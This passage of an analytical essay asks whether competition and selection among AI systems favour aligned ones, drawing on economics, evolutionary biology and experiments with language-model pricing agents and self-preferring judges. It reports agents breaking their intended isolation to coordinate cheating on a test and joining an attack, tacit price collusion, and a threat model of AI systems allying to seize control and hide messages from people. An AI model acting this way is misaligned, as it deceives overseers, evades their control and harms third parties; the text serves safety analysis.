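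We can extend the doctor's example to two dimensions. Suppose the systems share the doctor's aims except in two respects. The horizontal axis shows how much a system favours company A's drugs (positive) or company B's (negative). The vertical axis shows how much it pushes for more prescriptions than patients need (positive) or fewer (negative). The doctor is at (0, 0).

- Company A's system is at (2, 1).
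- Company B's system is at (−2, 1).
- A health insurer's system is at (0, −1).

With only the two drug companies, the hull is the horizontal line from (−2, 1) to (2, 1). The doctor is outside it because averaging the companies can cancel their favouritism but not their excess prescribing. Adding the insurer turns the line into a triangle that contains the doctor, who is the average of the three systems with weights of ¼ for each drug company and ½ for the insurer. Adding a hundred more drug companies instead would not have brought the doctor inside the hull if they all wanted more prescriptions.

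In general, the condition is that for every action *a* the user might take and every state of the world *y*,

|∑ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*,

where *u* is the user's utility, *U*ᵢ is the utility of system *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The constant *c* absorbs any bias that is equal across all actions, since such a bias does not affect which action looks best. The remaining mismatch is at most *ε*.

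#### Why competition helps

In the version with the fewest assumptions, each company commits to a system, and the user works out how well she would do with each one and uses only the best. The companies care about what she ends up doing, whether or not she chooses their system. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing only its own system, the user gets at least the utility that a perfectly aligned system would give her, minus 2*ε*.

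If the user were more than 2*ε* worse off than with a perfectly aligned provider, any company could win her over by offering the system that such a provider would build. But in equilibrium no company gains by doing so, so every company likes the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The weighted average of the companies' utilities must therefore be at least as high for the current outcome. That average matches the user's utility to within *ε* for each outcome, so she can be at most 2*ε* worse off, which contradicts the assumption.

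The companies have to respond to each other for this to work. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence attorney. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Her utility is exactly the sum of the two advisers' utilities, so the condition holds. But suppose each adviser acts as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence attorney calls every innocent defendant innocent, and also half of the guilty ones. He can't include more, because guilt and innocence are already equally likely when the judge hears "innocent", and she acquits only because she settles ties in favour of acquittal. She then averages 5/3 instead of 2, no more than if she had convicted everyone without listening.

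Collina and colleagues also prove results for a user who consults all the systems before acting. The same bound holds if a perfectly aligned system could teach her which action is best. If it could teach her only roughly how good each action is, they prove a looser bound for a user who honestly reports her beliefs and usually picks the action that looks best.

All these results depend on strong assumptions. The user must draw correct conclusions from what the systems tell her, and in the version where she picks one system, she must also predict how well each would serve her. The companies must reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games. The model has only one user, or many with identical aims, and its systems follow fixed rules after deployment. In a Nash equilibrium, no company can gain by changing its choice alone, but several might gain by changing theirs together,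 so the theorem does not cover companies that collude.

The theorem also does not describe selection, because no system disappears or is copied, and each one stays misaligned. Competition benefits the user while it lasts, but it does not produce an aligned system for the next generation to inherit. The theorem is about what users want, which may differ from what developers value.

#### The experiments

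Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of systems can match a person's preferences better than any single system. They prompted GPT-4.1 mini with 100 differently worded instructions to rate films as an average viewer would, then compared its ratings with real people's average ratings. The best weighted average of the 100 versions' ratings had about 71% less squared error than the best single version. An unweighted average did worse than the best single version, so the improvement depended on the weights.

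In a similar test on 1,000 ethical scenarios, a weighted combination cut the error by about 52%. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 mini also stood in for the human, so any moral bias in the model would have affected both sides of the comparison and gone unnoticed. A third test compared real people's answers to opinion polls with those of nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models again came closer to individual people than the best single model did.

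The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six systems. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. In most cases, going from one system to two significantly improved the user's outcome. These games had only a few states and actions, so they are a check on the theorem but provide little evidence about real AI companies.

#### A bias that every system shares

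The condition fails when every system errs in the same direction. Suppose the doctor can consult only the two drug companies, and both add 0.3 to the value of any prescription, on a scale from 0 to 1, but nothing to the value of prescribing no drug. Because both systems share this bias, averaging does not remove it. The constant *c* can at best halve the error, to *ε* = 0.15, so the guarantee falls by the full 0.3. Either company could win the doctor with honest advice, but both would then lose prescriptions they want, so neither may have a reason to offer it.

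The film data used for one of the small games contain a mild case. The systems in that game represent six groups of fans, and every group rates every film at least as high as the average viewer does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups overrate *The Shawshank Redemption* by 0.02 to 0.05 and *True Lies* by 0.07 to 0.15. Because the bias differs between films, a constant cannot fully correct for it.

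Collina and colleagues show that the condition will probably hold if developers try to match what the user wants and their errors are random and independent. With 10 actions and 10 states, their formula implies that 415 such systems are enough for a 95% chance of *ε* at or below 0.1. Fewer might be enough, since the formula gives every system equal weight. But if common data or copied methods bias all the systems in the same direction, no number of them is enough. Independence is doubtful because frontier models make correlated errors.

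## The second condition: the weaker variants are removed

Having many AI systems helps only if the worse ones lose ground to the better ones. Economists have argued about the same problem in markets since the 1950s, debating the market selection hypothesis, which claims that competition leaves only the firms that maximise profit. "Developer values" does not mean profit here, but the debate is useful because economists worked out when markets remove weaker firms.

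### The market selection hypothesis

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets can produce order even though managers cannot foresee the results of their decisions and so cannot follow the instruction to "maximise profit". Profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving, although none of them planned the trip well. The prediction depends on the other travellers running out of fuel, and it would fail if someone delivered fuel to every road.

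Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists may treat firms as if they maximised returns, because firms that happen to do so expand while the rest shrink. He allowed an exception for a failing business, which "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from outside" (quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, 2017). This exception may matter more than his general argument for AI developers that depend on investors' money.

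The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that the biological analogy leaves out human motives and decisions, which she thought any theory of the firm must include. She also complained that it gives the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'". Levallois argues in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that her objection was partly political, since she associated such analogies with social Darwinism, and reports that she later warmed to evolutionary economics. Selection can still act on the results of deliberate decisions. But her warning about naturalness applies well to AI, where someone decides whether an old model stays available or a struggling laboratory gets more money.

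In 1964 Sidney Winter asked under what conditions an evolutionary process would produce firms that behave as profit maximisers. He also objected that Alchian had not explained how a successful firm keeps doing what made it succeed, or how others copy it. Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which evolution does produce profit-maximising behaviour. Blume and Easley explain in their survey that prices in that model never change and every firm has the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always best.

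### Firms that grow from their own earnings

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, let prices change. Each owner in their model has one firm and cannot lend, borrow or invest elsewhere. The firm buys inputs with money kept from earlier sales and sells the output one period later. Owners foresee prices correctly, and nothing happens by chance.

In the simplest version, the owner of firm *k* reinvests a constant fraction *β*ₖ of its revenue. If each unit of money spent on inputs brings in *r*ₖ, the firm's capital grows by the factor *β*ₖ*r*ₖ each period. Its size relative to firm *h* therefore changes by

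(*β*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*β*ₕ*r*ₕ).

If the owners are equally patient (*β*ₖ = *β*ₕ) and *k* keeps earning a clearly lower return, the product of these factors approaches zero and *k* vanishes from the market. Blume and Easley prove a similar result for more general preferences.

A badly run firm can outgrow a well-run one if its owner is more patient and reinvests more. Suppose the well-run firm earns 1.10 for every unit it spends and its owner reinvests 90% of revenue, so its capital changes by a factor of 0.99 each period. The badly run firm earns only 1.05, but its owner reinvests 96%, which gives a factor of about 1.01. Its capital grows while the well-run firm's shrinks. A badly run firm can also survive if nobody else makes its product, because the price rises as its output shrinks.

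Even when the less profitable firms do go, the result can be inefficient. Blume and Easley give an example with four firms, which make the following amounts of two goods from one unit of input:

| Firm | Good *x* | Good *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 3 and 4 are wasteful. For instance, giving 30% of the input to firm 1 and 70% to firm 2 yields 0.335 of *x* and 0.73 of *y*, which is more of both goods than firm 4 makes. But if consumers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, firm 1 produces a glut of *x* when it grows too large. The price of *x* collapses and firm 1 makes a heavy loss. Then *x* becomes scarce and firm 1 recovers. Such swings reduce a firm's long-run growth because growth compounds. A firm that doubles and then loses 60% ends up at 80% of its original size, although its average change was +20%. Firms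 3 and 4 are less specialised, so they suffer less from the swings, and in simulations with strong enough swings only they survived.

Blume and Easley also considered an economy with only firms 3 and 4, and let a newcomer enter with firm 1's better technology. The newcomer lost its capital even when it started with a third of the total. But if firms 1 and 2 merged, they would drive out firms 3 and 4.

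### Firms that live on outside capital

Investors may speed up removal by moving their money to better firms. In Blume and Easley's model, an inefficient firm never gets any money if all investors forecast correctly. When their forecasts differ, a firm survives as long as its backers stay in the market, so the market selects among investors.

Investors with mistaken beliefs can survive in a market. In one example, one such investor always puts 87.5% of his savings into an efficient technology and the rest into one that is strictly worse than an available alternative. A second investor forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were rational. She takes over the market only if she starts with more than about 99.94% of the wealth. Below that, she puts too little into the technology he favours and too much into the alternative, so his main holding earns more than hers. At first, this more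 than covers his loss on the worse technology. He never disappears, so the worse technology keeps receiving money.

Blume and Easley chose the second investor's rule to make this happen, so the example proves only that removal can fail. In another of their examples, an investor who forecast correctly whatever others did would drive out the backers of badly run firms, but they doubt that real investors can forecast that well. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), they report that markets select investors with correct beliefs when investors are equally patient, total consumption is bounded and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. Selection can fail when markets are incomplete or consumption grows too quickly. Markets are incomplete for investors in AI because nobody can buy insurance against every way AI might turn out.

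### Whether profit maximisers survive

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached a more surprising result by adding chance. Their firms have random earnings and no risk-free way of operating, and a firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Returns diminish as capital grows. They define a profit maximiser as a firm that maximises the expected total of all its future payouts, with later payouts counting for less.

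Such a firm almost surely goes bankrupt. Extra capital protects it against a run of losses, but each further unit protects it less. Above some level, money is worth more to the owners than to the firm, so the firm pays out the excess. Its reserve therefore never exceeds a fixed ceiling, which leaves some chance of a run of losses long enough to ruin it, and a firm that faces that chance over and over is eventually ruined.

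A firm that pays out less can last forever. If it earns *m* per year on average with variance *s*, pays out a constant *w* below *m* and starts with capital *y*, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

A firm that starts with 20 million in capital, earns 10 million on average with a standard deviation of 10 million, and pays out 5 million has about an 86% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it paid out all 10 million, the chance would be zero.

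Investors still fund some of these cautious firms. The least productive firm that gets funding sets the return that investors can demand, and a more productive firm can pay that return without maximising profit. As new firms keep entering, those that last forever accumulate while profit maximisers eventually fail, so the share of maximisers among the survivors falls towards zero. Dutta and Radner found that the usual hypothesis holds if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, but fails if there is any delay in copying. People can copy a model's weights in minutes, but copying a laboratory's staff and computing capacity takes much longer, so AI companies probably do not fall under this exception.

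In Blume and Easley's result, the maximiser earns the highest return on whatever capital its owner leaves in the firm. Dutta and Radner's maximiser also decides how much to leave in.

The optimistic hypothesis holds in some harsh markets. In *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, Luo (2009) modelled firms that pick an output at random when they enter and never change it. One firm enters each period, and a firm must leave once its accumulated wealth is negative. If firms are small relative to the market and entry is cheap enough, the long-run survivors are very probably those that happen to produce close to the profit-maximising output, with the best technology and the most favourable demand. New firms keep pushing prices down until only these can cover their costs. The result depends on an endless supply of varied entrants and on failing firms not being rescued.

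### How fast selection works

Removal also takes time. Suppose a better variant makes up a share *p* of the population, and each of its copies leaves 1 + *s* times as many successors as a copy of the rest. The odds *p*/(1 − *p*) then grow by the factor 1 + *s* in every generation. Going from *p*₀ to *p*₁ takes

*t* = [ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))] / ln(1 + *s*)

generations. Between 1% and 99%, the odds rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. With an advantage of 5%, this takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.05, or about 188 generations.

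| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 924 |
| 5% | 188 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 100% | 13 |

If a generation is a yearly release, a variant with a 5% advantage needs 188 years to take over. To take over within ten releases, a variant would have to leave about 2.5 times as many successors as its rivals each time. This can happen in software, because customers can all switch to a better product within months. But a modest difference in how honest or careful two systems are could easily persist for longer than the industry has existed.

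Training is much faster. If each update raises the odds of a behaviour (how likely the model is to behave that way rather than another) by 5%, the behaviour goes from 1% to 99% in about 188 updates. Over a run of 5,000 updates, an increase of less than 0.2% per update is enough to produce the same change. The comparison is rough, because training adjusts one set of weights and its steps vary in size. Still, training can thoroughly establish a bad habit before customers have had any chance to reject it.

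A variant that has lost the competition can also remain in the population. After 188 generations, the weaker variant in the example still makes up 1% of the population. In a population of a million copies, that is 10,000 copies, and reducing them to one would take about another 189 generations.

### What keeps weaker AI systems going

An AI company that spends more than it earns can keep operating as long as investors cover the difference. A company that loses $2 billion a year and has $6 billion in the bank can make three yearly releases before it must close, and another $6 billion pays for three more. Even if customers prefer a rival every time, the company's survival depends on whether it can persuade investors. Dutta and Radner point out that a firm that can always refinance survives any number of crises. But if each rescue costs more than the one before, its owners will eventually prefer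 to close it.

Outside funding weakens selection by customers. It can keep bad companies in business, but also a developer whose safety work costs more than its customers will pay for. Whether weaker selection is good depends on what the customers would have selected.

**Models that stay available.** A developer can withdraw a model much faster than customers would abandon it. But it may retire models because they are old or expensive to run, which removes good and bad behaviour alike. It may also keep an old model because customers have built products on it or are attached to it, as OpenAI learned when users resisted the retirement of GPT-4o.

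Withdrawing a model from sale does not end its influence either. Suppose the company with five assistants withdraws the version that bluffs, but trains its next assistant on the highly rated conversations from all five. Many of those conversations came from the bluffing version, so the new assistant learns to bluff too. To eliminate the habit, the company has to remove the bluffing from the data and check every system trained on that data.

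The developer should still store its old models privately, so that it has alternatives if the current winner proves faulty.

A developer cannot recall open weights, even after publishing a better version. If 10,000 people hold copies and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting theirs on request, about ten copies will remain on average, and the chance that none remain is about 1 in 22,000. One copy is enough for the model to spread again. Competition can make a flawed open model unpopular but cannot reliably eliminate it.

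### Winners by luck or timing

Better variants often die out early. Suppose a new variant starts as a single copy, and each copy leaves 1.05 successors on average, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events). The probability *π* that the lineage lasts indefinitely satisfies

*π* = 1 − exp(−1.05*π*),

which gives about 0.09. So a variant with a 5% advantage disappears about nine times out of ten. A developer can improve those odds by starting with many copies, which is one benefit of a large launch, but a large launch helps a bad variant just as much.

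Long survival is also weak evidence of merit, because some members of a large group can last through luck alone. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and play a game of pure chance, tossing coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. To judge whether a long-lived company is good or lucky, we would need to know how many companies started and what risks they took.

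Timing and luck can also have lasting effects. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which weaker strategies often kept their place if they had gained a foothold early. It also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. In that model, very good results come increasingly from luck over time, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. An AI company that attracts users early could benefit from both effects, because it can use the resulting revenue and data to build its next model even if its first was no better than its rivals'.

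### Failures that leave no later round

When one of Alchian's travellers runs out of fuel, the others keep driving. Selection corrects a mistake only if it ruins the variant that made it and leaves the rest able to continue. An AI failure could kill the people who would have chosen something better, or leave them permanently unable to choose, and no later round of selection could then correct it.

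Slow selection makes such a failure more likely. Suppose a safe variant starts with 1% of the population and gains 5% per generation, because the dangerous variant also has everyday faults that put customers off. The dangerous variant's share in generation *t* is

1 / (1 + 1.05ᵗ/99).

These shares add up to about 95 over all generations, so the population takes on as much risk as if everyone had used the dangerous variant for 95 generations. If each of those generations carries a 1% chance of irreversible failure, the total chance is about 61%. If the safe variant instead left twice as many successors as the dangerous one, the total chance would be about 7%.

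The dangerous variant may have no everyday faults. A company that skips an expensive precaution saves money in every round until the disaster, so competition favours it until then. Dutta and Radner's profit-maximising firms likewise give their investors the highest expected payout but are certain to fail. An economy can tolerate these failures because new firms replace the bankrupt ones. But if an AI system's failure would ruin everyone, a developer or regulator has to withdraw it based on tests and forecasts, while it is still winning customers.

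## The third condition: no coalitions that decide who wins

Even with many different variants and reliable removal, a worse system can win through coalition effects, in which a variant's success depends on help from other variants or on harm to them. The variants don't have to agree on anything, just as two petrol stations can keep their prices high by watching each other's prices, without speaking.

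### How starting numbers can decide the winner

Suppose two types of AI agent compete. Type A has a fitness of 1, whatever the others do. Type B is worse on its own, but its copies help each other, so its fitness is

0.9 + 0.3*p*,

where *p* is B's share of the population. A few B agents among many A agents have a fitness of about 0.9, so B dies out. B beats A only when 0.9 + 0.3*p* is greater than 1, which means that *p* must exceed one third.

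In each generation the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are multiplied by 0.9 + 0.3*p*. If B starts with 30% of the population, it falls below 10% after 40 generations. If it starts with 40%, it passes 50% after 14 generations and 90% after 36. Two companies could therefore test the same two agents and reach opposite conclusions because one launched more copies of B.

If B agents win by sharing accurate information with each other, customers may get better service than A could give them. But if they win by writing each other favourable reviews, customers end up with the worse agent.

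Harm can produce the same threshold. Suppose B agents get no help and always have a fitness of 0.9, but they obstruct A agents, whose fitness falls to 1 − 0.3*p*. B again wins once its share of the population exceeds one third. This time selection lowers the population's fitness from 1 to 0.9, leaving every survivor worse off than the A agents were at the start.

### Why helping and harming can spread

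#### Help between relatives

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how a tendency to help relatives can spread even if it costs the helper offspring. By Hamilton's rule, it spreads when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the trait than a random member of the population. It is ½ for full siblings and 1 for identical copies. If help costs one offspring and gives the recipient 1.5, helping a sibling doesn't pay (0.75 is less than 1), but helping an identical copy does.

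Running copies of a model share all their weights, so the rule suggests that they could evolve to make large sacrifices for each other. If one copy ends its run early, the others still have the same weights. The copy resembles a skin cell, which helps a body whose eggs or sperm carry the same genes.

But shared weights don't always make two agents relatives in this sense. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents shared their weights but competed to pass on their prompts, so two agents with different prompts were rivals. And if every system in a contest already carries the helpful trait, helping one rather than another doesn't make the trait more common.

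#### Returned favours

Unrelated agents can also gain by helping each other if they meet repeatedly. Suppose the giver of each favour loses 1 point and the recipient gains 3, and each agent stops helping a partner that fails to return a favour. Refusing saves an agent 1 point now but gives up the net gain of 2 from each later round. If *w* is the chance of another round after each one, helping is the better choice when *w* is greater than the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain, which here is one third.

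The agents must be able to recognise each other and remember what happened. The first agent to adopt this strategy also gains nothing, because nobody returns its favours, so the strategy, like type B, needs partners before it can spread.

#### Competition between groups

Helpers can lose to free riders within every group and still become more common overall. Suppose there are two groups of 100 agents, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20. If *h* is the share of helpers in a group, each free rider leaves 1 + *h* successors and each helper leaves 0.9 + *h*.

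| | Helpers before | Helpers after | Free riders before | Free riders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 | 136 | 20 | 36 |
| Second group | 20 | 22 | 80 | 96 |
| Both groups | 100 | 158 | 100 | 132 |

The helpers' share falls from 80% to 79% in the first group and from 20% to 19% in the second. But it rises from 50% to 54% overall, because the group with more helpers grows faster. The effect lasts only if new groups keep forming with different proportions of helpers. Otherwise free riders eventually take over each group. A developer who sells teams of agents and copies the most successful team would create this kind of selection.

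#### Spite

A firm can also survive by hurting its rivals more than itself. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that firms with market power, meaning their decisions affect prices, can outlast profit maximisers this way.

For example, suppose two firms make the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the first firm makes 6 units while the second still makes 4, the profit per unit falls to 2, so the first firm earns 12 and the second earns 8. This spiteful choice lowers the first firm's profit by 4 and its rival's by 8, so the first firm survives if investors close the less profitable one.

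A firm gains less from spite in a large market, because it can hardly affect the price and any harm it does is spread across thousands of rivals. This is one reason the first condition matters for the third. Only a few companies build frontier models, so their market is closer to the two-firm example than to a market of thousands.

### Price collusion between language models

Economists call it "tacit collusion" when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether language models do this. Four firms sold similar products in a simulated market for 200 rounds, and an inexpensive model from the Claude, Gemini, GPT or DeepSeek family set each firm's prices. Lee told the models to maximise long-run profit and showed them the previous 20 rounds, but did not mention coordination. The models could not communicate.

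The competitive price was 1.33, and firms acting together as a monopoly would have charged 2.05. Lee scored each market by its profits, with 0% for competitive profit and 100% for monopoly profit.

| Models in the market | Average score over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
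| One of each | 2% |

The GPT agents scored badly because their prices usually drifted far above the monopoly price and customers stopped buying. They were not competing hard.

Which model earned the most depended on which models it competed against. Four Gemini firms competing with each other earned far more than four DeepSeek firms did, but when two of each shared a market, the DeepSeek firms scored 87% and the Gemini firms 59%. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00, which helped to keep prices high. DeepSeek agents then charged slightly less and took more of the sales. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five.

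If firms in that mixed market copied the agent that earned more, they would replace Gemini with DeepSeek. The market could end up with four DeepSeek agents, lower profits and lower prices. So selection can break up a coalition whose leader bears most of the cost. This is only an inference from the results, because Lee did not let agents replace each other or test markets with three firms of one kind and one of another.

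Mixing models is not a reliable defence against collusion. Mixed markets averaged 31% and uniform markets 40%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The market with all four models was, however, clearly less collusive than the average uniform market. Lee used one prompt and cheap models with reasoning off or at a minimum, so stronger models may rank differently.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which language-model agents reached high prices without instructions to collude. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into the agents' reasoning, prices rose. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that telling agents to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. But Lee describes an experiment by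 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while outside enforcement did. Those agents chose quantities rather than prices, which may explain the difference. A developer would have to test such an instruction in its own market before relying on it.

Lee also cites evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that profit margins rose when both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. As with type B, the benefit depended on how many others had adopted the same strategy.

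### Models that judge other models

Developers often use language models to judge answers and then train on the winning answers. If a judge favours answers from models related to it, it can help those models spread without communicating with them.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from other text better than chance. When they trained models to recognise their own text more accurately, the models also favoured it more strongly. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between products, academic papers and films described by either a person or a language model. The models tended to choose those described by a language model.

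These experiments used models that are now old, and a judge may just prefer a style it has learned, but the reason for the preference doesn't change its effect on selection. Suppose two variants are equally good, but a related judge prefers the first in 60% of comparisons, and each round of training multiplies the ratio of the first variant's share to the second's by 1.5 (60/40). Starting from equal shares, the first variant reaches 88% after five rounds. A judge from another company may help, but frontier models from different companies also make correlated errors of judgement.

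### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest documented case of unplanned cooperation between AI agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

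Many of the agents could not solve their tasks in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to pass by cheating. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and a few agents assigned tasks to many others. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour, and each participant could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 showed an interest in learning how the test was scored, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 showed a wish to help their peers or return favours.

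Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, occasionally after other agents pressured them. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly, and METR did not notice any benefiting from others' work without contributing. Coordination sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody answered.

About 95% of the participants ran on a single OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The sacrifices therefore look like help between relatives. Hamilton's rule describes how selection would spread such behaviour, but nothing in METR's account shows that selection produced it here. One researcher offered the simpler explanation that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which METR did not investigate.

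The incident matters for selection because the coalition formed around a test score. METR did not see the agents find a general way to fool the test during the period it studied. If the agents had found one, a developer who chose systems by their scores could have picked a system whose copies helped each other cheat over one that worked honestly alone.

Conclusions about the agents' motives require some caution. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to analyse it. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

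### Cooperation that developers want

Developers want many agents to cooperate. For example, one agent may write code while another tests it and reports every fault it finds, which gives the developer better code. But if the two agents approve each other's faulty work, both may score well while the developer gets worse code. The two cases differ in whether the developer would still approve of the help after seeing everything the agents did.

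Even welcome cooperation makes it harder to choose the best agent. Suppose agent X completes 90% of its tasks when it works with copies of itself but only 60% with other partners, while agent Y completes 80% with any partner. A developer who tests each agent only with its own copies will choose X, but customers who combine agents from several companies would be better off with Y. Testing each agent with a range of partners would reveal X's weakness with other partners, though it costs more.

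People can belong to coalitions with AI systems too, as when users campaign to keep a model that its developer wants to retire.

### Whether rival AI systems would restrain one another

Some researchers hope to protect people from untrustworthy AI systems by having the systems check each other. This fails if the systems collude. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can make collusion very difficult, even among systems far more capable than people. He repeated the argument in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which lists the conditions that matter.

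| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plan that survives some refusals | A plan that one refusal can ruin |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Restricted communication |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge |

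Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to choose the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. They can get better answers by asking several different systems for proposals and having others look for faults. No single system needs to be trustworthy, because one honest critic may be enough to expose a deception.

Suppose a plot succeeds only if 20 systems all stay silent, and each has a 95% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is about 36%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 95%. Adding more systems therefore provides much less protection when they resemble each other.

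The argument assumes that developers can control what information reaches each system and can make the systems differ in ways that matter. It mainly concerns systems that answer questions or propose plans, not agents that act freely in the world. The July incident shows that restrictions on communication can fail, because OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents but they communicated for days. It does not refute the argument, since the agents were able to communicate and most were copies of one model. METR describes an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. The attack continued, which suggests that a refusal protects people only if it blocks the plan or alerts someone who can.

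Opponents of Drexler's view reply that AI systems with different goals could still gain by allying against people. Suppose two systems each get 10% of what they want while people remain in control. If they seize control together and divide the gains, each gets 50%. If they fail, people shut both down and they get nothing. Each system then expects more from the alliance than from obeying people if the chance of success exceeds 20%.

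People could respond by rewarding a system that exposes the plot. If the reward is certain and gives the informer 30% of what it wants, joining the alliance is the better choice only if the alliance has more than a 60% chance of success. Opponents doubt that such offers would work with systems much more capable than people. Those systems might predict each other's decisions, inspect each other's code or hide messages in ordinary text. People could do none of this reliably, so they would struggle to make a deal the systems trusted.

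This case for an alliance also depends on strong assumptions. The systems must care about distant outcomes enough to risk being shut down, and they must trust each other to share the gains. If one system expects another to take everything after they win, it may do better by staying on the side of people. A system that only answers the current question may have no interest in an alliance.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several rival superintelligent systems would be safer for people than a single dominant one. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, so a single dominant system would probably not be an ally, but about a tenth of a large population should be. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that long conflicts between the systems could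 harm people even when many of the systems are allies.

The example assumes that each system's values are drawn independently. If all the systems inherit the same flaw, adding more systems would not give people more allies.

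## The fourth condition: whether fitness tracks what developers value

Even when the first three conditions hold, a market can fill with systems their developers regret, because the traits that help a system spread may not be the ones its developer wants. An equation from evolutionary biology expresses this problem exactly.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that splits the change in any population average into two parts. Let *v* be a variant's value, meaning how closely it behaves as its developer would want on reflection. Let *r* be its relative fitness, which is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness. Then

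Δ*v̄* = Cov(*r*, *v*) + E(*r*Δ*v*).

The change in average value from one generation to the next is the covariance of value with relative fitness, plus the change introduced in transmission.

The covariance measures selection. The fourth condition requires it to be positive, which means that more valuable variants tend to leave more successors.

The transmission term measures how successors differ from the variants they came from. Δ*v* is the average value of a variant's successors minus the variant's own value, and E averages this over all variants, weighted by relative fitness. A change to a model therefore counts in proportion to how much the model is copied, so repairing a model that nobody copies adds nothing to the term. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) stresses that this term covers every influence on average value apart from selection. For AI systems, it includes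 retraining that improves a model and careless distillation that makes one worse.

### Three models and an improvement that does not last

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Three models start equally common, and their successors are exact copies, so the transmission term is zero.

| Model | Fitness | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 1 |
| Flattering | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Poor | 0.8 | 0 |

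Average fitness is 1 and average value is 0.433. To find the covariance, we multiply each model's relative fitness minus 1 by its value minus 0.433, then average the results. The products are 0 for the honest model, −0.027 for the flattering one and +0.087 for the poor one, so the covariance is 0.02. Average value therefore rises to 0.453 in the next generation, entirely because the poor model declines.

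| Generation | Honest | Flattering | Poor | Average value | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
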